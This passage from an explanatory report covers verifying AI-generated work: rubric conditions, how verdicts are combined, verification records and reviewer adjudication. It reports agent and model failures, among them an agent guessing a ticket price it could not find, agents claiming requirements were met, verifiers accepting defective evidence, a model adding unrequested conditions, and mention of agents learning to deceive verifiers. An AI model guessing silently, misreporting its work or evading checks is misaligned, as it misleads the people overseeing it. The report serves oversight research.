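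Negatively worded conditions cause a different problem. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a criterion that a medical answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer consisting entirely of questions failed the criterion, but then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. It is safer to word every condition so that "yes" means the work is good on that point.

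### Combining the verdicts

The strictest rule requires the work to pass every condition. If a correct report passes each of 12 independent conditions with probability 0.95, it passes all 12 with probability 0.95^12, or about 0.54. The full list therefore rejects about 46% of correct reports, though each condition alone rejects only 5%. The table gives the share of correct reports that would pass lists of different lengths.

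| Number of conditions | Must pass all | May fail one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 6 | 74% | 97% |
| 12 | 54% | 88% |
| 24 | 29% | 66% |

If 12 conditions reject correct reports independently of one another, each must pass 99.1% of them for 90% to pass all 12. Fewer correct reports are rejected overall if the conditions tend to reject the same ones. If each condition passed 95% of correct reports and all 12 rejected the same ones, 95% would pass them all.

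A list that rejects 46% of correct work can do harm even if it catches every error. If 80% of the repairs then succeed and a fifth of the false alarms lead to damage, the check helps, by the reliability formula, only when less than about 90% of the work was right to begin with.

A less strict rule requires only a certain share of the conditions to be met. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) use such rules in a system that checks the claims in research papers against the literature, the derivations, the code and the design of the experiments. Their lenient rule accepts a claim if at least one of the applicable checks finds sufficient support, the moderate rule if at least two thirds do, and the strict rule if all do. For a claim with four checks, the minimum is therefore one, three or four. No rule accepts a claim with an unresolved contradiction. The lenient rule accepted 84.7%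 of the claims that annotators had judged sound, but also 10.4% of those they had judged flawed or questionable. The moderate rule accepted 77.6% of the sound claims and 6.8% of the flawed or questionable ones.

The billing system ranks failures instead of counting passes, because some failures are worse than others. If the notes contradict a billed item, or the bill breaks a catalog rule, the system rejects the whole bill. Otherwise, if it could not assess some part, it gives no decision, and if the notes merely lack a required detail, it reports insufficient documentation. It accepts a bill only when the notes support every item. A yes-or-no result would not distinguish a contradiction from a missing detail, which a doctor can often supply.

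Once each condition has its own verdict, applying the rule is mechanical, and a program does it better than a model. Yue and colleagues replaced the program that assigned the final status with a model that had the complete rules. They did not change the claims, the evidence or the judgments of whether the evidence was sufficient. The share of bad claims labeled as supported, which they call false support, rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share identified as flawed or questionable fell from 76.4% to 71.3%.

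The model also accepted more sound claims, 80.9% compared with 77.6%. But a looser standard does not explain all of its mistakes, because the program with the lenient rule accepted more sound claims than the model did and fewer bad ones. The developers tested only their own system, which runs on GPT-5.5, and newer models may follow rules more faithfully. There is still little reason to use a model for this step, since a program costs almost nothing to run.

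### Why content mattered more than format

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much a list's strictness depends on its conditions, its format and the model that applies it. They invented 12 cloud computing systems, each with two serious security weaknesses and several minor ones that a report could mention or leave out. The main test had 24 correct reports and 48 with one flaw each, such as a missed weakness or an exaggerated danger. A Claude model compared every report with a full inventory of the system, and a report passed only if it met every condition.

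For each system, a researcher wrote six conditions by hand, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote twelve. The table gives the share of correct reports that passed when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged them.

| How the judge used the conditions | Six hand-written | Twelve generated |
|---|---|---|
| As separate yes-or-no questions | 95.8% | 4.2% |
| As one paragraph, with one verdict | 97.9% | 4.2% |
| Scored from 1 to 5, with at least 4 needed on each | 95.8% | 8.3% |

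Both lists caught every flawed report in all three formats. Replacing Sonnet with the smaller Haiku or the larger Opus changed little. The hand-written questions still passed at least 95.8% of correct reports, and the generated questions still passed at most 4.2%.

The generated conditions included things that the task had never required, such as a recommendation to switch off anonymous access. A correct report without that recommendation does not meet the condition, so it fails in any format, and a better judge would only fail it more reliably. The length of the list was a smaller problem than its content. Even when the list was cut to the four generated conditions that Opus had ranked as most important, only 20.8% of correct reports passed. Going from two hand-written conditions to six raised the catch rate from 52.1% to 100% without rejecting any more correct reports.

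The researcher who wrote the conditions by hand had designed the scenarios, and so knew which findings mattered and which were optional, while Opus had only the inventories. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people write better lists than models. When given 36 reports marked "pass" or "fail", Opus revised one of its earlier lists, which had passed 5.6% of correct reports. The revised list passed 81 to 83% of them and still caught everything the earlier one had caught. The examples gave Opus most of the information about the standard that it had lacked.

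The format of the conditions and the choice of judge do matter when a verdict is borderline. Asgari and colleagues also had the three models rate reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness, and required a 5 on each. Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. In another test, Sonnet judged whether 160 answers and summaries were faithful to their sources, using ten generated conditions. It passed 41.2% of the faithful ones when the conditions were separate questions and 75.0% when they were one paragraph. One condition forbade any inference beyond what the source directly supports, but answering a question from several passages takes a little inference, which the human annotators had accepted. A judge that reads the conditions as a paragraph can overlook a borderline point, but when every separate question must get a "yes", a single "no" fails the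 work. All the judges were Claude models, so differences between judges from other companies could be larger.

An overly strict list can look good in testing if most of the test reports are flawed. The earlier generated list caught 98.6% of flawed reports. It would be right 89% of the time on a test set in which nine out of ten reports are flawed, but only 52% of the time on a set with equal numbers of correct and flawed reports.

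### Finding the condition at fault

When a list rejects too much correct work, its owner needs to know which conditions are responsible. Counting how many reports fail each condition is misleading, because one report may fail several. Asgari and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who produced it. If the conditions are added to an empty list in random order, the verdict changes to "reject" at the first condition the report fails. Each of the *k* conditions the report fails is equally likely to come first, so each is responsible for 1/*k* of the rejection, and the other conditions for none.

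The conditions a report fails share responsibility for its rejection equally. A condition's total share across the correct reports is its blame for false rejections, and its total across the flawed reports is its credit for catches. If a correct report fails only the condition about anonymous access, that condition takes all the blame. If a flawed report fails that condition and two others, each gets a third of the credit, and removing any one of them would still leave the report rejected. The method only covers flaws in the labeled examples, so a condition that guards against a rare flaw may get no credit.

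Removing a bad condition is better than relaxing the rule to allow any one "no", which is quicker but lets more flawed reports pass. On a larger set of 108 reports, allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed the generated list from 5.6% to 69.4%. The list that Opus had revised from examples caught all 72 flawed reports in that set, but 24 of them failed only one condition, so allowing one "no" would have cut its catch rate to 67%.

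### Omissions that no condition mentions

Splitting "the report is complete" into separate conditions can make an omission harder to catch, because the list then covers only what its writer thought of. In the larger set, 12 reports left out a real weakness that Asgari and colleagues had withheld from the list writers' inventories. The hand-written conditions caught none of these omissions, while the list that Opus had revised from examples caught all 12. The revised list included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. None of the conditions added in that revision caused a false rejection.

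Sonnet later revised this list, replacing the open question with the specific items it expected to see. The revised list caught only 3 of the 12 omissions. The exact rate is uncertain with so few cases, but the list missed omissions because a condition that names certain items can't catch the absence of another.

Replacing the list with one overall verdict would not solve the problem. When the judges had no conditions, Sonnet passed every report that had missed a planted weakness, Haiku passed 83.3% of them and Opus passed 75.0%. The open question worked because it asked directly about completeness and the judge had a full inventory to compare with. Someone checking a summary of fifty witness statements has no such inventory and would still have to read the statements.

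The billing experiment shows that specific conditions do help when the writer knows what might be missing. Hölter and colleagues ran four models on 36 invented cases. In the full system, a program checked catalog rules such as maximum quantities, while the model compared each billed item with the doctor's notes and the catalog's documentation requirements. For example, to bill a venous blood sample, the notes had to show that the doctor took blood and took it from a vein. A second version removed only the documentation requirements. In a third, the model received the whole catalog and decided the entire case in one request, without the program.

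The notes lacked a required detail for 14 items. The table shows how many of these each model recognized, followed by the results for whole cases.

| Model | Missing details found, with and without requirements | Cases right: full system, without requirements, single request | Bills wrongly accepted, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13, 7 | 28, 31, 35 | 0, 2, 0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 5, 0 | 22, 20, 19 | 5, 10, 14 |
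| Qwen3 14B | 14, 11 | 33, 31, 32 | 0, 3, 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12, 11 | 28, 32, 32 | 1, 1, 0 |

All four models recognized more missing details when they had the requirements, but Gemma and the smaller Qwen model decided more whole cases correctly without them. Across the four models, the system wrongly accepted 6 bills with the requirements and 16 without them, but it also made fewer correct decisions with them, 111 out of 144 compared with 114. The requirements made the system more cautious without making it more accurate overall. Part of the reason is that the system discards a finding of support or contradiction if the model does not quote the notes exactly. It discarded 21 such findings in the two versions that used the program, and 19 of them were correct.

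The sample is too small to show more than the direction of the effect. Each model ran only once, so the variation between runs is unknown, and the smaller Qwen model's decline from 12 to 11 is a difference of one item. All four models ran on the same 14 items, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four separate experiments would be. Claude drafted the cases and two of the researchers edited them, with no independent annotator. The models were small enough to run on local machines, and stronger ones might detect more missing details without a list.

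Fitting the conditions to the work also reduces omissions. Yue and colleagues tested this on 60 research papers. A list with the same questions for every paper identified 70.4% of the bad claims, while questions chosen to suit each paper's claims identified 77.0%. Adding questions about secondary claims raised this only to 78.3%, and the share of sound claims accepted fell from 78.1% to 76.6%.

### Revising a list

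Asking a model to look for gaps and ambiguities in a good list can make the list much worse. Asgari and colleagues had models revise the hand-written conditions for four rounds. The share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run with Opus and to 11.1% in another. Haiku's revision also ended at 5.6% and Sonnet's at 63.9%. The models had mostly added demands for advice on fixing the weaknesses, which the task did not require. In nearly every system, Opus deleted the open question about completeness from the list based on examples, calling it vague.

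Opus wrote both the conditions and the tests for them, and the tests did not reveal that the list rejected 94% of the real correct reports. The tests were 72 sample reports with the verdict each should get, and the judge agreed with Opus on 71 or 72 of them in every round. Opus had written its "good" samples to its own standard, so they contained the advice that its conditions required.

Limiting the model to deleting and merging conditions did no damage on the security reports, but it lowered the pass rate for correct conversation summaries by about 8 points because the merged conditions were longer. The best safeguard protected conditions that came from a person or from labeled examples, and rejected any change that made a correct example fail or removed the only condition that a flawed example failed. This kept nine of ten revised lists within five points of their starting quality.

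Han and Kim tried a different way of revising a list without human labels. They gave five models from three companies the same conditions and identified the ones the models disagreed on most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those conditions to make them clearer. For comparison, it also rewrote an equal number chosen at random from the rest.

The models scored news summaries, medical answers and chat responses that people had already rated. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rewriting the disputed conditions raised agreement among the models on the summaries from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other conditions had hardly any effect. Agreement with the human experts did not detectably change (a difference of −0.007, with a 95% interval from −0.037 to 0.021). On the medical answers and chat responses, the rewriting did not raise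 agreement among the models by at least 0.05, the smallest gain Han and Kim had decided in advance to count, and agreement with people did not clearly change either.

A likely explanation is that an ambiguous condition has several readings, and disagreement among models shows that it is ambiguous but not which reading people intended. Rewriting the condition selects one reading, and the models then agree on it even if it is the wrong one. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear conditions, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. Smaller conditions are not necessarily clearer. Splitting the instructions for the summaries into a list, without rewriting them, slightly lowered the models' agreement, from 0.577 to 0.556.

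### People working from a list

A list could help human reviewers in a different way, by saving them from searching a long record for the points that matter. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to carry out tasks.

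In the first study, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists every step with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three participants noticed.

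The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of requirements and assumptions. For the aquarium task, an assumption might be that the family does not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Participants recognized 65% of wrong answers with the list, 52% with the linked text and 39% with the flowchart. They also took longest with the list. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the list may have had easier tasks.

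The third study balanced the tasks. Each participant judged four answers with the normal display and four with an improved one that added requirements, assumptions, highlighting and links to the evidence. Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the normal display and 77.1% with the improved one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two fewer right answers with the improved one.

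When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the improved display and 271 with the normal one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the improved display and 3.6 with the normal one. These averages come from 11 to 13 judgments each, so both effects are uncertain. Greater confidence in wrong answers is still worrying, because a confident reviewer has little reason to look again.

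Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wrote the lists by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still appeared with a green check mark. They acknowledge that these marks may have reassured people, which could explain the added confidence. A list that leaves the verdicts blank, or takes them from an independent check, might work better, but they did not test either.

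Yue and colleagues report a much larger benefit from a list with independent verdicts. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience reviewed 36 papers under three conditions, and no student reviewed the same paper twice. Working alone, they found an average of 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes. With a FactReview report, which puts the flawed claims first and links each to the evidence, they found 9.4 in 25 minutes. That count includes only real problems, not any false criticisms the students adopted from the report.

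## Records of what was checked

A verification record shows who checked what, the evidence used, and the result. A later reader can rely on the check without repeating it, or repeat only the part that looks doubtful. For example, FactReview stored a link to the evidence with every verdict, so the students who worked from a FactReview report could trace each criticism to its source.

### What a record contains

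Here is an invented record for the wrong figure in the Boeing report.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Draft 3 of the cost report, with the file's fingerprint |
| Condition | The cost of goods sold matches the filing |
| Evidence and location | Draft, second paragraph: $71.2 billion. Annual filing, income statement: $63.1 billion |
| Method | Compared the two amounts after confirming that the year and the units agree |
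| Checker | An accountant who had not seen any model's opinion, with the date |
| Verdict | Not met |
| Left unchecked | The 8.3% rise and the supply-chain explanation, which both depend on this figure, and all other costs |

A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, so any change to the file gives a different code. If the Writer corrects the figure, this record still describes draft 3, and draft 4 needs its own check.

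The record should name the version the reviewer actually read. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of ten mathematical results that were produced by a model and announced by OpenAI in August 2026. An early objection to one proof was that a condition had a probability the wrong way round. The objection made sense for the formula the reviewer had, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. A record that named the extracted text, rather than just "the manuscript", would have pointed to the cause.

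The last field matters because "no error found" can describe very different amounts of work. One assessment of the first OpenAI result confirmed a central constant but did not rederive all the estimates behind the proof. Sienicki and Sienicki label a result "verification incomplete" when the checking was not deep enough to support a judgment either way. They apply this label to the eighth result, where a reviewer found no error but considered several steps too compressed to check.

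A record of what was checked raises three separate questions: whether it exists and is consistent, whether its evidence supports the verdict, and whether keeping it makes review more accurate. Most studies don't address the third.

### Evidence from the right place and time

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system for computer networks that several agents configure together, each controlling one router. A router can accept a command without the network as a whole working as the operator intended, so EvidenceNet collects new observations from all the routers concerned after the change.

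In EvidenceNet, trusted software rather than an agent writes a record of each observation. Each record contains the source router, the exact query, the complete output with its fingerprint, who requested and collected the output, the time, and a counter that rises with every configuration change. EvidenceNet declares the job complete only if every required observation has a valid and current record, the contents pass fixed tests, and a model verifier agrees.

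The researchers replayed the commands from 45 agent runs, of which 32 produced a working network. EvidenceNet accepted all 32 and rejected the other 13. A method that had only the log of executed commands accepted none of the runs, because the log could not show what the commands had achieved. Similarly, a log entry showing that an agent opened Boeing's filing doesn't establish that the figure in the draft matches the filing.

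A second test used 27 dossiers, each a full set of records for one decision. The observations in them looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, belonged to a different record or predated a fault. A method that judged only the content accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's fixed rules rejected them all. In 18 of these cases the network was working, so the rules rejected bad evidence for a true conclusion. In the other nine, the network was broken, and the content-only method wrongly accepted the work as finished.

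These tests depend on the routers reporting honestly. A fingerprint can show that nobody has altered an output since it was collected, but not that the output was true.

### Defects that both model verifiers accepted

EvidenceNet's rules cover only the problems its developers anticipated. To test whether a model would notice other problems, Zhang, Huang and Qiu made four altered versions of each of six clean dossiers, each version with one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output attributed to a command that was not on the approved list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a router.

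GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each judged every dossier three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted all 6 clean dossiers and all 24 altered ones every time. A rule-based checker accepted the 6 clean dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones.

The checker's perfect score is weak evidence of its general ability, because the researchers wrote its rules for exactly those four defects. The models' result is more informative, though neither model is among the strongest current ones. A verifier with a catch rate of up to about 12% could plausibly miss all 24 cases even if they were independent, and they are not, because they include four versions of each dossier. The identical verdicts on all three attempts are not reassuring either, since a verifier can be consistently wrong.

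The experiment supports turning every known defect into a rule. It doesn't show that models are useless for catching unfamiliar defects, which would be their job in such a system. But the researchers acknowledge that the model verifier showed no benefit in any of their tests.

### A supported verdict on a misread source

Even when a record is complete and current, the person or model that wrote it may have misread the source. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, measured how often this happens in a system that reviews scientific papers using a small model trained for the task. The system reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of claims, open questions and notes. It marks each claim as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. Every strength or weakness in the final review must cite entries in the log.

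Two experienced reviewers audited 120 points from the reviews of 30 papers, together with the 172 log entries that those points cited.

| Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| The cited log entries support the review point | 98.3% of points |
| The log entry is faithful to the paper | 87.2% of entries |
| The point has support, and all its entries are faithful | 84.2% of points |

The percentages imply that the log supported 118 points, but only 101 of them rested entirely on entries that represented the paper accurately. The other 17 followed from entries that misrepresented it, so someone who compared the review only with the log would have found nothing wrong with them.

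One of these points was about a paper on filling in missing data in physical simulations. A table in the paper listed the error for several settings of the method.

| Setting | Error in the paper | Error in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5336 | 0.5251 |
| 90% | 0.5251 | Not given |
| 100% (the older method) | 0.7023 | 0.7023 |

ProReviewer took the value for the 70% setting from the row below. The review's conclusion that the new method beats the older one still holds with the correct value. But anyone who used the log to choose a setting might pick 70%, although 90% had the lower error.

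Other entries reported the numbers correctly but added an explanation that the paper never gave. One review criticized a method for saving little, because certain parts of the model account for most of the computation. The criticism depends on this explanation, which is attributed to the paper in the log but does not appear in the cited passage.

The audit covers only what ProReviewer wrote down and cited, so it can't show how many errors in the papers the system missed. Most of the labels also come from a single auditor, although the two auditors agreed 95% of the time on the six papers they both labeled.

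### Going back to the source

A system can catch some misreadings by returning to the source before it accepts a claim as evidence. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called Sauron that does this. Sauron judges whether an agent's work meets a list of conditions, using the final files and the trace, the log of everything the agent did.

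In their running example, a personal assistant has updated a report on a user's savings, and one condition is that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data. Sauron handles it in four steps:

1. An investigator, which is a language model, searches the files and the trace. It finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data.
2. It submits each finding as a claim with an exact location, such as a cell in a spreadsheet or an event in the trace.
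3. A separate evidence verifier retrieves the material at that location. A program compares exact values, while claims that need interpretation go to a model that sees only the claim and the cited material. If the material is missing or doesn't support the claim, the investigator gets the claim back with a reason.
4. The investigator proposes a verdict, here "unmet", and the system accepts it only if verified claims support it.

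Sauron then stores a receipt with the verdict, the reasoning, the verified claims and their locations. It also keeps rejected claims. If the investigator runs out of time, Sauron counts the condition as unmet but marks it to distinguish it from a failure supported by evidence.

This procedure could have caught the misread simulation table if the claim had pointed to the exact cell. If the claim had pointed to the whole table, a model would have had to find the right row and could have made the same mistake.

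Sanayei and colleagues compared the verdicts of a verifier, Sauron, with human judgments of 2,586 conditions from 100 tasks. Running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet conditions, and 94% of its "unmet" verdicts were right. The best competing verifier scored 94% and 90% on the same measures. In a separate test, Sauron caught 97% of 637 planted faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean cases. The researchers wrote the faults from templates, so the result may not carry over to agents that have learned to deceive a verifier.

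Sauron's judgments differed from the human annotators' on 65 conditions. All but three of these differences were about what the condition meant, and Sauron's interpretation was usually stricter. Checking evidence against its source can't settle differences in interpretation, so the record also needs the exact wording of the condition.

### What a verdict depends on

Some verdicts are right only if something else is true, and a record can include that condition. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) presents a set of agents that check the proofs in statistics papers. The agents translate each theorem and its proof into Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. Each result then receives one of four verdicts.

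| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified unconditionally | Lean accepts the paper's proof with no outside assumptions |
| Verified conditionally | Lean accepts the proof if certain listed statements are true |
| Issue recorded | A second agent has confirmed a problem, if possible with a counterexample |
| Unfinished | KAPPA reached no conclusion, and the record gives the reason |

For a conditional verdict, the record lists every statement that the proof uses without proving it and how each one entered the argument, for instance whether the paper cites it, asserts it without proof or relies on it without mentioning it. A statistician then knows what remains to be checked. "Verified" alone would suggest that the whole argument is sound, even if it rests on a lemma from another paper that nobody has examined.

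Lean can also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A separate agent therefore compares each translated theorem with the printed one before any proving starts, and a fingerprint reveals later changes. The comparison still relies on a model's judgment, but the report prints both statements so that the authors can repeat it. Anyone can reproduce the rest of the evidence without a language model.

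Records can also expose errors in a summary of the review. She and Wang ran KAPPA on a demonstration paper with two short lemmas. One lemma, that *x*² is at least *x* for every real number, is false for *x* = ½, and KAPPA found this counterexample. An agent then found nine problems in the draft report by comparing it with the stored records. One was a repair that no reviewer had suggested for the false lemma.

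### Recording what a person decided

A record of who approved AI-generated work and when doesn't show what that person considered. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes recording human decisions at four fixed points when software checks research results.

| Point | What the person decides |
|---|---|
| Before the tools run | What the claims are, what would count as success, and which interpretations the software must not choose by itself |
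| After the tools have run | Whether the software interpreted ambiguous claims as intended |
| After an audit of the checks | What to do where a tool checked something other than the claim: try again, accept the result with a label, change the claim or stop |
| At the end | Whether to accept the verdicts, what to change in the paper, and how to classify unclear cases in the record of who decided what |

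The proposal addresses the same problem as KAPPA's comparison of statements. A tool can reliably check the formula or program it receives, but a model wrote it from the author's text and may have changed the meaning. Eigner and colleagues argue that no algorithm can always detect such changes, and that the person responsible for the claim should make some of the choices between interpretations.

They illustrate this with the claim that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*) for *x* ≥ 0 is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Their software detected that 0.37 could be exact or rounded and checked both interpretations, refuting the exact one and proving the rounded one. The record contains both results, and the author has to say which was meant.

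The proposal also includes a report on how the person and the model worked together. The report quotes the person and counts the corrections each made to the other that changed the course of the work. It gives no overall percentage for the model's share, because a single conceptual correction and a thousand lines of code can't be measured on the same scale.

Eigner and colleagues ran the tools on an example with two claims, but did not run the audit or the report on the collaboration. They acknowledge that the same model wrote the formulas for every tool, so one misreading could appear in all of them. The example shows how the first steps would work, but not whether people make better decisions at these points than they would with an ordinary draft.

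### Whether keeping a record improves review

The evidence on accuracy comes from versions of these systems with a part removed. When Fang and colleagues replaced ProReviewer's log with free-form reasoning, the average quality of its reviews, rated mostly by other models, fell from 0.57 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not measure whether this version found fewer errors. The log is also the system's memory, since at each step the model otherwise sees only the latest section it opened and the paper's table of contents. The drop therefore shows that a reviewer needs notes while working, but it does not necessarily show that a stored record makes the verdicts more accurate.

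A test with planted errors comes closer to measuring accuracy. ProReviewer reported 27% of the logical errors inserted into 115 papers. A system with the same underlying model and similar training, but without the log or the step-by-step reading, reported 17%. The comparison doesn't show how much the log and the step-by-step reading each contributed.

ProReviewer's logs recorded more of the errors in papers than its reviews reported. Fang and colleagues inspected 50 cases in which the review failed to mention a conclusion that no longer fitted the results. In 44% of them, the log had recorded the inconsistency, but the review covered other weaknesses instead. The reviews reported 27% of these errors, and if the 50 cases are typical, the logs recorded about 59%. An editor with access to the log could find some of the errors omitted from the review, though it is unknown how many sound claims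 the log also marks as weak.

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron without the step that checks claims against their sources. On 860 conditions, this cut the cost by 40% and lowered F1, a score that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, from 0.96 to 0.93. Removing the verifier's access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Access to the trace thus mattered much more than having a second component confirm the verifier's findings. They did not test a version without the receipt, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

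She and Wang compared KAPPA with the same language model using Lean directly. On the longest paper, the model alone classified fewer results correctly, and it reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower versions. KAPPA never reported more than its Lean evidence supported. But KAPPA also has separate reviewers and a fixed procedure, so its records may not explain the difference.

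None of these studies compares people who had to justify their verdicts with people who did not. Having to cite a line in the filing could make an accountant more accurate, because they would have to open the filing. But citing also takes time, and it could discourage them from reporting a well-founded suspicion that is hard to document. The medical-billing system lost correct findings from its model in a similar way when the model's quotations were not exact.

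## Settling disagreements between reviewers

Two careful reviewers can disagree about the same draft. If a draft attributes Boeing's higher costs to supply chains, one accountant may object that Boeing never gives that explanation in its filing, while another may think a general remark about suppliers is enough support. Adjudication is a further judgment that settles such a dispute or decides whether a reported error is real. It can protect sound work from mistaken criticism, but it can also dismiss valid criticism.

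Four procedures are common.

| Procedure | What the adjudicator sees | Mistakes it can remove | Mistakes it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The work and its evidence, usually without the other votes | A mistake that only a minority makes | It outvotes the one reviewer who noticed a real error |
| Third reviewer | Only the disputed item, sometimes with more evidence or the first two verdicts | A mistake by one of the two reviewers | It sides with the wrong reviewer |
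| Judge who hears both sides | An argument for the criticism and one against it, with or without the work itself | A criticism that fails once someone points to the right passage | It believes the more persuasive side |
| Attempted refutation | One reported error and the evidence, with an instruction to disprove it | A false report | It rejects a real error that is hard to prove |

When verdicts are yes or no, calling a third reviewer only for disputes gives the same result as a vote of three and takes fewer reviews. The third reviewer can do better than a vote only by seeing something the others did not, such as the full filing. None of the four procedures catches an error that every reviewer missed, and models often miss the same errors.

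### Votes and tiebreaks

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints and had AI systems review them. Three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then voted on whether a review had found a particular planted error, and were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 cases. If the vote was split or confidence was low, one model judged the case again with the whole paper attached. This happened in 34.9% of cases but reversed the majority in only 2.7% of all cases, or about 110.

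The voters had an easy task, because they knew what the planted error was and only had to look for it in the review. It is harder to decide whether an unexpected criticism is correct. The model that took the second look, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also voted in the first round, so some of its agreement with the majority is agreement with its own earlier votes. Zubeldia and colleagues call the procedure highly self-consistent, but they compared it with a human annotator on only one paper.

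A third model had more disagreements to settle in a study of AI scribes, the software that drafts clinical notes from consultations. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or invented consultations through three commercial products, which produced 565 notes. A model searched the notes and proposed 5,898 errors that it considered important enough to examine. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute every one. They agreed on 86.2% of the candidates, and GPT-5.4 decided the remaining 812, upholding 195. The panel confirmed 618 errors in all, nearly a third of them through this tiebreak.

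Even so, the tiebreak hardly changed the total. In a sample of 1,295 candidates, Opus alone confirmed 121 and the full panel confirmed 134. The panel added 38 candidates that Opus had not confirmed and dropped 25 that it had. The total can therefore stay nearly the same while many verdicts change. The comparison doesn't show whether the 38 added candidates were right more often than the 25 dropped ones.

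### Letting reviewers argue

Reviewers who discuss a case can correct each other, but they can also talk each other out of a right answer. Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a discussion between two agents in *Adversarial Review*. A reviewer comments on a program, a critic examines the comments, and the two discuss them until they agree, for up to five rounds. A third agent changes the program only after the discussion ends. All three agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

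This arrangement did best on a set of 105 programming tasks, solving 87%, compared with 82% for a system in which a meta-reviewer combines three independent reviews. It did worst when Qiu and Gill scored the reviews by comparing the agents' comments on 100 real pull requests with those of the original human reviewers.

The score was F1. If *P* is precision, the share of the system's comments that match a human comment, and *R* is recall, the share of human comments that the system matched, then

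F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Suppose human reviewers make four comments on a change and a system makes five, two of which match theirs. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.44. If the system adds three speculative comments that match nothing, F1 falls to 0.33. F1 also counts a correct comment as wrong if no human made it, so it measures agreement with human reviewers more directly than correctness.

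The discussion protocol scored 0.457, below a single reviewer (0.495), the meta-reviewer system (0.501) and a pair of independent reviewers (0.503). Qiu and Gill looked into two of the poor results and found a different failure in each.

One problem was that the critic added speculation. The reviewer had found a real bug but also listed two or three vague concerns. The critic agreed with all of them and added another guess. The final review had five comments, and the model that scored it judged three of them to be fabricated.

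The other failure was false agreement. The reviewer approved a change, but the critic pointed out a bug, which Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic dropped the concern, and the final review left out the bug. The meta-reviewer system, whose reviewers don't communicate with each other, caught the same bug.

Qiu and Gill then rewrote the instructions to require concrete evidence for every criticism. A critic who disagrees must either cite code that contradicts the reviewer or say that it has no such code for its concern. The reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the problem, so it can't dismiss a concern by sounding sure. The revised protocol scored 0.533, the highest of the five results.

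That score is probably too high, because Qiu and Gill revised their protocol after inspecting the failures and then tested it on the same 100 pull requests. They also revised only their own protocol, and a single reviewer with the same demand for evidence might have improved as much. The rule is sensible and clearly addresses false agreement, but it does less to prevent speculation, since the reviewer still keeps every comment that the critic accepts.

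*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026), a system for reviewing and revising computer science papers before submission, gives the two sides of a disagreement different jobs so that neither has to persuade the other. Three model reviewers read the whole paper and list its problems. Serious criticisms that could reasonably be disputed go to a trial. A defense argues against the criticism and can draw on the entire paper, while a jury of models judges the criticism from the relevant passages. A program counts the jury's votes and calls a larger jury if too few agree.

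The defense is useful because a criticism can look right until someone points to another section. For example, a reviewer may complain that a claim has no experimental support when the experiment is in an appendix. The jury can reject a defense that doesn't fit the passage. The trial has three possible outcomes: drop the criticism, let the system repair the paper, or leave the matter to the author. Criticisms go to the author when they are valid but a machine should not try to fix the problem, such as a missing experiment.

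Wang and colleagues tested PaperJury on 12 papers and asked experts to judge a sample of the criticisms without seeing its verdicts. The experts agreed with 88.7% of the verdicts, excluding cases where they could not tell. Of the 39 dropped criticisms the experts could judge, about five were valid.

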